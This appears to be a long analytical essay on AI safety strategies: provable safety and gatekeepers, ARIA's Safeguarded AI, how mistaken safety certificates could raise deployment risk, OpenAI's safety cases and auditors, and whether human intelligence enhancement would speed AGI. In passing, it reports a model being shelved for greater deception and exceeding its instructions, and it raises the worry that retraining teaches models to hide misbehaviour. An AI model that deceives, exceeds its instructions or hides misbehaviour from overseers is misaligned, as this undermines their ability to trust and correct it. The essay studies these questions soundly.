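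### What the critics say anyone can prove

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that he estimates a million developers use. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that advocates of formal verification claim too much for it. He considers it hopeless to verify the weights of even a small language model, and he thinks a verifier's conclusions are irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as exact. He still wants verification to be one of several approaches to AI safety.

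Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote both *Provably safe systems* and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that verifying the weights of a transformer is unlikely to be practical. That is why both papers rely on gatekeepers. The AI can use any method to find a solution, but it has to supply a proof that the solution meets the specification. This answers the objection about weights but makes safety depend more on the world model and the specification.

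Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a design has "just moved [the original problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why they expect it will or won't. Andrew Dickson, the other main critic, makes a similar point about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had formally verified that the onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed.

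Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. A prediction that the temperature will be below 50 degrees is correct whether it turns out to be 20 or 45. To guarantee safety, a model only has to avoid ruling out anything that could really happen. She also points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But as she notes, nobody has certified how far the springs might differ from real rubber. The robot shows that a rough model can be useful, but a safety guarantee requires showing that the model never leaves out a danger, which is harder.

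Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough models are possible because an AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious threat, and it couldn't do that in a world too chaotic to predict. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who says the world can't be modelled at all. But the argument doesn't show that people could read or check the model such an AI uses, and the proposed approach depends on world models that people can audit.

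### Three proofs for a DNA machine

The sharpest disagreement is about DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to propose that synthesis machines should have to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. He said this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson argued that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years.

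Omohundro denies that he and Tegmark proposed this. He has in mind a list of approved sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. The proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else, even if a hostile AI controls the computers around it. Engineers could plausibly prove that without knowing any biology. But the board would still have to decide without a proof which sequences are safe, and approve every new treatment before the machine could make it.

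Ammann's proposal is more ambitious. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she would check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells and model whether any pair could let the virus in. This requires simulating only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover poisons or anything that causes harm without entering human cells. Ammann accepts that the full system she describes is beyond current abilities.

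*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does propose what the critics object to, though. One of its worked examples calls for an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Omohundro's approved list is an answer to the criticism of his earlier paper with Tegmark, but not to the criticism of this example.

The easier proofs cover less. An approved list leaves nearly all the biology to the board, and a test for cell entry misses some kinds of harm. A proof that a sequence is harmless would cover what people care about, but it is far out of reach. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore partly right that advocates move the problem. Moving it to a board may still help, because other experts can inspect the board's list and the AI is prevented from ordering anything else. A buyer who saw only "verified safe" on a certificate would not know which of these the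 engineers had proved.

### What else is in dispute

Dickson thinks advocates promise failure rates of zero for AI systems in the physical world. Ammann says proofs vary in strength. Some show that an event, such as two machines running at the same time, can't happen. Others put an upper limit on an event's probability, or show that an estimate will become correct given enough computing time. All are relative to a model that can include uncertainty. She describes the approach as safety engineering, not a complete solution to AI risk.

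Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. It might have a hidden back door or a manufacturing fault. Ammann would use tamper-resistant hardware, and cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system. That makes fraud harder, but it adds the assumption that the hardware works as intended, which could be false.

A clever AI might also hide something dangerous in a solution that meets the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that no other solution exists. The AI could then only give the one correct answer or refuse, which would leave it almost no way to hide anything. This would work for some mathematical problems, but most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions. For those, she suggests limiting how much choice the AI has.

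The two sides also disagree about whether people would keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software, even if AI writes and verifies it, can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks a tool that only answers questions is trivial to turn into an agent, because someone can keep asking it what to do next and carry out the answers. Omohundro replies that gatekeepers exist to control such agents, but he worries that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to do harm. A gatekeeper protects a DNA machine only if the machine's owner installs it. Ammann adds that the approach is poorly suited to making chatbots safe, because people can talk about anything, so it would not cover the most familiar AI products.

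Both advocates give good reasons to pursue proofs despite these gaps. Ammann says every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and with hers they are at least written down where others can challenge them. A company that relies on testing also assumes that it tested for the right harms and that its tests resemble real use, but it may never state these assumptions or estimate the chance that they are wrong. Omohundro goes further and argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find any weakness. If he is right, a proof is necessary but still not sufficient, a difference that matters most to whoever has to decide what a certified system may do.

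### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million British programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, set it up with Dalrymple as programme director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with the kind of quantitative guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. One part would create the language and software for writing world models and checking proofs, another would develop AI to help experts build the models, and a third would test the results in real applications. For the AI research, ARIA (2025) offered a single £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

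ARIA never awarded it. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected throughout the previous year. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities he needed without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have turned down every applicant. ARIA decided to stop the selection and broaden the software tools instead. The tools were originally for control systems in the physical world, but would now also verify software, hardware and groups of AI agents. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

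The programme has since moved further in that direction. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus of its applied work. It said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme had been meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to such AI. Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA published a new plan in May 2026, which starts from the problem that AI agents write software far faster than anyone can check it. Some of the funding ARIA offered in 2026 was for teams to attack verified systems, which is a sensible way to look for the sort of faults that Fonseca and colleagues found.

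ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and its reason for cancelling the grant was not a finding that guarantees about the physical world are impossible. But for now the programme will mostly produce proofs about software, where verification has its best record and people need to model much less of the world. A verified firewall could make a power grid much safer from hackers, but it would not show that an AI running the grid was safe.

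The change may also help AI developers directly. Dalrymple said ARIA would release its tools for free and that AI companies could use them to train their next models, because a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests. He called this "a win-win", since better models would make the tools more valuable. It would also be intentional capability leakage. Training against proof checkers was already raising models' scores on mathematical tests before ARIA changed course, so the tools may add little that companies couldn't get elsewhere.

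## How misplaced confidence could change decisions

An incomplete proof does harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose engineers prove that an AI-run DNA machine has at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its specification, provided their model of human biology is right. The engineers know how much depends on that condition. But a manager briefing the board may leave it out, and the press office may shorten the manager's summary to "proven safe".

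People who read only the summary then lower their estimate of the risk. The developer may release the system earlier, or stop paying people to monitor it. A regulator may let certified systems skip an inspection, and an insurer may charge less to cover them, which gives the developer less reason to be careful. Customers may connect the system to equipment they would otherwise have kept separate.

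The process can also stop early if the manager passes along the condition or the regulator treats the proof as one piece of evidence among several. Some developers would have released the system regardless of what the engineers proved.

### When a certificate raises the risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer deploys an AI system only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. Before certification, the true risk is 10% and the developer knows it, so it waits. To earn a certificate, its engineers fix some faults, which lowers the true risk to 6%. The developer reads the certificate as a guarantee, believes the risk is 1%, and deploys. The system is safer, but the world now faces a 6% risk from a system that would otherwise not have been deployed. If the developer had believed the correct figure of 6%, it would have waited.

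A bolder developer that accepts any risk below 15% would have deployed at 10% anyway, so the certificate lowers the risk from 10% to 6%, even though the developer still believes the wrong number. But the developer might also drop other safeguards. If it ends a monitoring program that would have prevented half of all catastrophes, the risk doubles from 6% to 12%, which is higher than the 10% risk without a certificate.

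| Developer | Risk without certificate | Risk with certificate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have waited | 0% | 6% | +6 points |
| Would have deployed anyway | 10% | 6% | −4 points |
| Would have deployed anyway, but drops monitoring | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

If developers keep their other safeguards, the overall effect depends on how many certified systems they would have held back without the certificate. Certificates raise the total risk if:

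share of certified deployments that the certificate caused > (risk without certificate − risk with certificate) ÷ (risk without certificate − risk of waiting)

With these numbers and no risk from waiting, the right-hand side is (10 − 6) ÷ (10 − 0), or 40%. If 40 out of 100 certified deployments would not have happened otherwise, they add as much risk as the improvements to the other 60 remove.

But waiting may also be risky, because a rival could deploy something worse in the meantime. If the risk from waiting is 3%, the break-even share rises to 57%. If it is 6% or more, these certificates can't raise the total risk, because deploying the certified system is no more dangerous than waiting.

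### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot-air pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

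Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that BAE's safety work had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was among them. BAE still gave its customer the impression at meetings in 2004 that the work was finished, and QinetiQ approved it without reading BAE's reports properly. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

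Haddon-Cave also found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. This weakens the Nimrod as an example of a certificate that changed a decision, since the air force was already flying the aircraft and would probably have continued without one. The safety case did its harm by letting people believe that someone had looked for the danger. The Nimrod case is better evidence for the earlier step, in which decision-makers receive an unfinished analysis as if it were finished. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short enough for people to read.

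The Nimrod safety case was an engineering argument, much of it based on inspections and judgement, so its failure is weak evidence about the reliability of mathematical proof. A proof checker would reject a proof with 40% of its steps missing, but it would not detect a hazard that had been left out of the specification.

### Do people take more risks when they feel safer?

Risk compensation means taking more risks because some protection makes them seem less dangerous. Researchers have looked for it mostly in traffic and medicine, with mixed results.

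Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) reported on a Munich taxi company that had fitted anti-lock brakes to some of its cars. The company's taxis had 747 accidents over three years, and the cars with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been due to chance. Observers who posed as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and were worse at staying in their lanes. The drivers seem to have cancelled out the safety benefit by driving less carefully.

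This effect is much less apparent with bicycle helmets. In 2019, Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make cyclists take more risks. Eighteen found no support for the idea, two supported it and three had mixed results.

The British PROUD trial is closer to the case of a certificate because participants knew whether they had protection. McCormack and colleagues gave 544 men who have sex with men a daily pill that prevents HIV infection, either at once or after a year. In the first year, three men in the early group caught HIV, compared with 20 of those still waiting. Somewhat more men in the early group reported sex without condoms with ten or more partners, but the two groups had similar rates of other sexually transmitted infections. If feeling protected led men to take more risks, the effect was far too small to cancel the pill's benefit.

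Child-resistant medicine caps are a possible example of people trusting a protection too much. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that the caps had made American parents careless, and estimated that this led to about 3,500 extra painkiller poisonings of young children a year. But in a 1996 study of prescription medicines, Gregory Rodgers estimated that the caps had cut child deaths by about 45% and prevented some 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. They studied different medicines and different outcomes, so they could both be right. Neither could observe how parents would have behaved without the caps.

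James Hedlund reviewed this research in 2000 and proposed that people are more likely to compensate for a protection when they notice it, feel its effect, have a reason to change their behaviour and are free to change it. A safety certificate for an AI would probably meet all four conditions. Developers would advertise it, it could remove an obstacle to release, competition would give them a reason to move faster, and few laws would stop them. But the analogy with drivers is limited. A taxi driver who corners too fast endangers himself, while an AI developer would impose most of the danger on other people, which might make it less cautious than the driver.

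### Safety improvements in a race

Models of competition between AI developers suggest that compensation could be stronger among them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. They found that more teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger. Robert Trager and colleagues modelled how developers trade safety against performance. They found that a safety discovery can sometimes raise the total risk because developers respond by pursuing more performance.

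A simple race shows how this can happen. Two developers each choose a speed. A developer's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the sum of both speeds, and the risk of catastrophe is *k* times the winner's speed, where *k* measures how dangerous speed is. Each cares only about winning and surviving, so a developer with speed *x* whose rival has speed *y* tries to maximise:

*x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) × (1 − *kx*)

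When each developer responds as well as it can to the other, *kx* equals one third, so the risk of catastrophe is about 33% whatever the value of *k*. If safety researchers halve *k*, both developers go twice as fast and the risk stays the same.

False assurance makes this worse. Suppose the researchers halve *k*, but a certificate convinces both developers that it has fallen to a quarter of its original value. They go four times as fast, and the true risk doubles to about 67%.

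This result holds only if going faster costs nothing. If speed is expensive, developers give up only part of the safety gain. If a law or a chip shortage keeps them from going faster at all, halving *k* halves the risk. The model can't predict what real companies would do, but it suggests that a certificate is less dangerous when something other than the developers' own estimate of the risk limits their speed.

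### Safety cases for training AI

Verifiers can't handle networks as large as leading language models, so no AI company could have released one because of a valid proof that it was safe. Companies have based these decisions on tests, monitoring and judgement. A mistaken proof could in principle affect a decision about a much smaller network, but for the most capable AI, harm from a mistaken proof is still a prediction.

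Such a proof would most likely enter a decision through a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A summary can easily drop the context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for AI by why a catastrophe would be unlikely, for example because the system is unable to cause one or because the developer has strong enough controls. A proof about a gatekeeper could support the argument about controls, but the safety case would then lack everything the proof left out, unless someone added it.

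On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Because the proposal applies to training, a mistaken safety case could let a company create a dangerous model.

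Several of OpenAI's guidelines address failures like those in the Nimrod case. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports that someone outside the group that wrote a safety case must write a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run. This is much safer than approving a case and never revisiting it.

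In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He distrusts listing the remaining risks one by one. He would also give both the board and technical staff a veto, so that approval doesn't depend on one level of management.

Written dissent is only useful if staff feel free to object. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken rules on sensitive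 information and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but staff may become more cautious either way.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also resigned that autumn. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blamed the company's culture of rushing from launch to launch rather than any missing rule. Haddon-Cave, too, largely blamed the failure of the Nimrod's paperwork on the attitudes of the people who produced it.

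By November OpenAI was using safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to public release. OpenAI says the new requirements slow releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". In terms of the threshold example, that confidence could mean that the risk has fallen, that OpenAI believes it has fallen, or both. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. This shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop, but because bad test results prompted the decision, it doesn't show whether anyone would reject a model that had a persuasive but mistaken safety case.

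Outside assessors may help answer that. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months. They will examine several claims, including whether OpenAI's training has rewarded models for working against their developers. Apollo plans to publish its limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Still, an assessor who reads the evidence and reports what is missing would do what Haddon-Cave found QinetiQ had failed to do.

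OpenAI has since suggested tying progress across the industry to evidence of this kind. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a plan that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The plan doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it. If governments or companies adopted the plan, developers who passed a threshold would have permission to build something more powerful, so a mistaken pass could do more harm than a mistaken report that nobody had to act on. But the thresholds would also hold back developers who would otherwise have gone ahead without evidence.

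### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on independent checks of AI. One of them, SB 813, directs a state agency to decide by 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". An audited company may pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

Earlier versions of California's SB 813 would have given the auditors' approval more weight. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarizes one version, which included a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models when someone sued them for harm. In a later version, a new commission would have set minimum standards and a more demanding "advanced" tier, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature dropped both ideas.

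The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a court much more freedom. An audit done to one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers don't have to hire an auditor before releasing a system, and the agency must state publicly that it isn't endorsing any AI. These provisions make a mistaken certificate less likely to change a decision. A developer that passes an audit can still lose in court, so it still has a reason to look for dangers the auditor missed.

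AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by the law. They may not audit a company if they have an interest that would impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

A covered audit under SB 813 examines the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A company could have all of them in place and still build an unsafe system, but the public may not notice the difference between compliance and safety. In a California State Senate press release, SB 813's author, Jerry McNerney, called the law a way to help ensure that AI "remains safe and beneficial". Customers and insurers might take a good audit as proof of safety, despite the state's disclaimer.

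The effect on decisions is still unknown because California has years to set up both schemes. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI supported both bills and wants Congress to require independent assessments nationally. If Congress made a passing assessment a condition of release, assessors' mistakes would matter more than under California's voluntary system.

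### Proofs compared with ordinary tests

Defenders of provable safety can reply that people already act on evidence that misleads them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed. The company built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access. Learning from the failures worked because they were survivable. As Ammann argues, a proof also has the advantage that its assumptions are written down.

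The threshold example supports this reply in one respect. Suppose the cautious developer already believed, based on ordinary tests, that its system's risk was 3% when it was really 10%. It would have deployed even without a certificate, and the work needed to earn one would have lowered the risk to 6%. The more often ordinary tests lead developers to underestimate risk, the fewer deployments a flawed proof can cause.

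But a proof might persuade people who wouldn't be persuaded by test results. Officials who know that tests can miss things may assume that a proof can't, and few of them could check its premises. Researchers could measure this effect by giving regulators the same evidence about a system, describing it to some as a test result and to others as a proof, and asking whether they would approve the system. They could also check whether stating the premises next to the headline figure changes the answers. A certificate that puts the risk at one in a million might persuade far fewer people if the same line gave a 5% chance that its biological premises were wrong.

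## Whether enhanced humans would build dangerous AI sooner

Research on brain emulation or provable safety could do harm if it stalls partway or if people wrongly believe it has succeeded. Human intelligence enhancement could do harm even if it succeeds, because if everyone can have it, as Benson-Tilsen assumes, some of the people it makes more intelligent will go on to develop AI.

Supporters want large gains in intelligence and mostly expect them to come through reprogenetics, which *New cause area* defines as biotechnology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15 points. Benson-Tilsen counts a gain of 30 or 50 points as strong enhancement. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations, or 105 points, above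 average. Only about one person in a trillion would naturally be that far above average, so probably nobody ever has been. No IQ test could confirm such a high score, because test makers calibrate their tests on a few thousand ordinary people.

### The case for smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is impossible, but in *Why would making humans smarter help?* they argue that people are not yet good enough at telling a real solution from one that just sounds right. Alchemists were sure they were close to making gold, and a similar mistake about superintelligence could be fatal. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, so some people can get a hard problem right mostly by thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond him would notice when they were fooling themselves and stop expecting bad ideas to work.

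Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced humans would be much easier to trust than an AI because they would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. But they say the people chosen should already be visibly altruistic, the enhancement should be gradual, and the institution they work in should give them good incentives. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it reasonable to worry about a power grab. They also say governments would have to halt the AI industry first, because enhanced researchers might solve alignment given years or decades, but not in a six-year race against that industry.

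Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chosen team that works during a halt, while Benson-Tilsen defends a technology that any parent could use, with or without a halt. General access could add many people to AI companies, whereas a chosen team would add few, so someone can accept the plan for a team and still think general access would make matters worse.

Benson-Tilsen's own case, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, begins with the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 as a check on people's bias towards the status quo. He thinks that making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk from AI, and that present human intelligence is very unlikely to be the safest level. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably lower the risk, though he admits that this isn't really a proof.

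His first answer is the weak point. Someone who thinks AGI will kill everyone and only delay helps might well say duller researchers would be safer because they would take longer to build it. Benson-Tilsen suggests another reply in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology has adapted to people as they are, so a fast change could do damage even if the present level of intelligence is not special in itself.

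His better argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, building an AI that turns out well takes more understanding than building one that wreaks havoc, and people can't gain that extra understanding by trial and error. If alignment is held back by a lack of ideas, extra brainpower should help alignment more than AI development.

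He also expects more intelligent people to be harder to recruit into dangerous work because they would see its consequences sooner. He thinks AI researchers would find it harder to carry on if many people who clearly understood more than they did called AGI too dangerous to build. Yudkowsky and Soares's book website, If Anyone Builds It, adds that smarter people might negotiate better treaties, and that faster progress in science and medicine would weaken the main excuse for building superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen presumes this last effect is not very large, since many people who work on AI want money or status.

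### How the same brainpower could speed up AI

Benson-Tilsen wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to look for an argument that could change his mind about enhancement. He doesn't believe every reason he lists. Some give him "real pause", but he still favours enhancement.

Benson-Tilsen's list depends on a rough distinction between what he calls Red and Blue AI research. Red research means running proven ideas on huge numbers of chips, as the large AI companies do. Blue research means looking for new ideas, and it needs little more than a desktop computer. Blue research depends more on hard thinking, so smarter people would speed it up more. They might also be drawn to it because it is technical, ambitious, full of puzzles and possible to do alone. Regulators would struggle to detect it, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it is what brings AGI closer in the long run.

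Red research would gain less directly from human enhancement because money and hardware limit it more, but it pays very well. Enhanced children would grow up hearing warnings about AI and seeing the salaries, and so far the warnings have not stopped AI companies from recruiting. The companies would have the means to seek out the most able of these children. The companies might also hurry to finish their AI before a more intelligent generation replaced or stopped them. A government might hurry too if a rival country had enhanced its citizens.

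Regulation would speed up much less. People already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it takes a lot of work, and listeners need time to accept it and decide what to do. Most of the voters and politicians involved are already alive and won't have been enhanced. Benson-Tilsen compares them to authorities trying to stop tax evasion or pirated films. If the evaders get far enough ahead, enforcement may collapse suddenly.

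Extra intelligence might also help alignment less than it helps capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can try something and see whether the system improves. They can then combine a new training method with existing designs, and many teams can work at once. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems that worry them most, and they often make progress by learning why some kind of solution can't work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Researchers have shown that whole families of proof can't settle it, and a newcomer who doesn't know this will probably waste years on one of them. Alignment may also require patience, humility and judgement, which IQ tests don't measure. Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment gains mainly from having a larger number of extremely intelligent people, while AI development also gains from people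 who are only somewhat more intelligent.

Enhanced people could also be harder to govern. Others might struggle to understand what they were doing, catch their mistakes or notice when they were lying. Parents who used a controversial technology early might care less about rules than most, and might pass that attitude on to their children. If the first enhanced generation formed a close community, its members could make the same mistakes together and persuade everyone else to let them build AGI. Benson-Tilsen uses the analogy of a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not the self-control.

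His general answer to all of this is that if society now steers its most able people into building dangerous AI, that is already one of the main sources of danger, and correcting it will take brainpower too. This is a good reason to work on the problem, but enhanced people would have to correct society before too many of them joined AI companies, and he gives no reason to expect that they would.

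### When both kinds of research speed up

Byrnes expects enhanced people to do better research on both alignment and capabilities, which would leave the overall situation about the same. But Benson-Tilsen points out in his list that if alignment is already behind, AGI would then arrive sooner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment needs 60 more years of work at today's speed and AGI needs 20. Doubling the speed of both shortens these to 30 and 10. AGI still comes first, and people have ten years to regulate it instead of twenty. Let *a* be the factor by which enhancement speeds up alignment and *g* the factor for AGI. Alignment comes first only if:

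60 ÷ *a* < 20 ÷ *g*, which means *a* ÷ *g* > 3

So alignment research has to speed up more than three times as much as AGI research. If AGI research became 1.5 times as fast, alignment research would have to become more than 4.5 times as fast.

This leaves out the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, and it assumes that enhanced researchers are available today. Suppose instead that governments halt AGI research for 35 years while alignment research continues, and that enhanced researchers double the speed of both from year 25. In year 25, alignment research has 35 years of work left at the original speed, so it finishes 17.5 years later, in year 42.5. AGI research resumes in year 35 and takes ten years, so it finishes in year 45.

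| Scenario | Alignment solved | AGI built | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, no enhancement | Year 60 | Year 20 | AGI, by 40 years |
| No halt, both doubled from today | Year 30 | Year 10 | AGI, by 20 years |
| 35-year halt, no enhancement | Year 60 | Year 55 | AGI, by 5 years |
| 35-year halt, both doubled from year 25 | Year 42.5 | Year 45 | Alignment, by 2.5 years |
| The same, but a fifth of AGI research continues during the halt | Year 42.5 | Year 40.5 | AGI, by 2 years |

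During a halt, enhancement can change whether alignment or AGI comes first even if it speeds up both kinds of research equally, because alignment researchers benefit from it for ten years while AGI research is stopped. But as the last row shows, AGI comes first again if only a fifth of AGI research continues in secret. Blue research is the kind most likely to continue during a halt, and the kind Benson-Tilsen expects enhanced people to speed up most.

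Byrnes also argues that even very intelligent people need time to think one step after another, and that they may need experimental data that takes years to collect. If so, alignment research might not double in speed however able the researchers are, and enhanced people would benefit from any slow experiments that others had already started.

### Would enhanced people be safe themselves?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that large numbers of greatly enhanced people would pose a harder alignment problem than AI does. An AI developer can read at least some of a model's reasoning, copy the model, restore an earlier version and retrain it, but nobody can do any of this to a person. Every enhanced person would be different, and testing how a genetic change affects character would take twenty years. People also have a long record of lying and plotting for power. Millidge expects an AI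 to be able to learn human values about as well as a person can, because he thinks those values come mostly from culture and language.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* answers him by arguing that somewhat altered people who grow up in somewhat altered societies will have values close to ours, while an AI is a new kind of mind with a very different upbringing. It adds that enhancement would be slow enough for governments to respond to each step, and that the gene variants people already carry would limit it for a while. The children would also grow up in many families and countries, and no company would own all of them. One commenter would accept one enhanced person in a hundred being a psychopath because the other 99 could deal with that person, whereas a single dangerous AI can copy itself.

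The reply is convincing about a modest change in a mixed population, but less so about people 105 points above average, since no such person has ever been observed. Some of Millidge's tools for controlling AI are also less useful than they sound. Retraining a model until it stops misbehaving may only teach it to hide the misbehaviour, as Wentworth fears.

Enhanced people could make AI more dangerous even if they meant well. Many of the people who build AI now are kind and sincerely want it to go well. If their enhanced successors shared their values and were better at the work, AGI would come sooner.

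### What able people do now

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* objects that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them, including the most celebrated mathematicians, are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might never have heard of the risk, but most of them now have, so the commenter suspects that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with choosing the right problem. If so, enhancement would do little to improve humanity's poor strategic judgement and might leave humanity with harder problems to deal with.

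There are about 11 million such people if the world average is assumed to be 100, and about one million if it is assumed to be 90, but the objection holds either way. Benson-Tilsen called the objection a good question he was still thinking through. He guessed that enhancement would remain very valuable, but that it would also be valuable to influence other traits and give enhanced children a healthier culture to grow up in.

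The objection doesn't show that intelligence makes no difference, because hardly anyone of any intelligence works on AI risk. A fair test would compare how often highly able people and everyone else work on AI risk. It would also count how many highly able people build AI, since the balance between those reducing the risk and those building AI is what matters.

Long-term studies of gifted children offer some evidence about which careers able people enter. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed several groups of Americans who did exceptionally well on mathematics or verbal tests by about age 13. In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 participants from the top 1% in mathematics, about four decades after they took the test. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, 2% were top executives at large or well-known companies and 2%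 were lawyers at major firms. Together they had published 7,572 academic articles and obtained 681 patents, far more than a random group of Americans would have.

The same researchers also followed 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 44% of them had a doctorate. Many held senior positions, spread across medicine, business, law and science.

This evidence supports Benson-Tilsen's premise that very able people add a great deal to research, but it does not show that they would go into AI in large numbers. However, these people chose careers when AI was a small academic subject, and it is now one of the best-paid fields for a gifted programmer. The studies also can't show what would happen if someone raised a child's intelligence, because the participants differed from other children in more than their test scores. For example, they often had educated parents and good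 schools.

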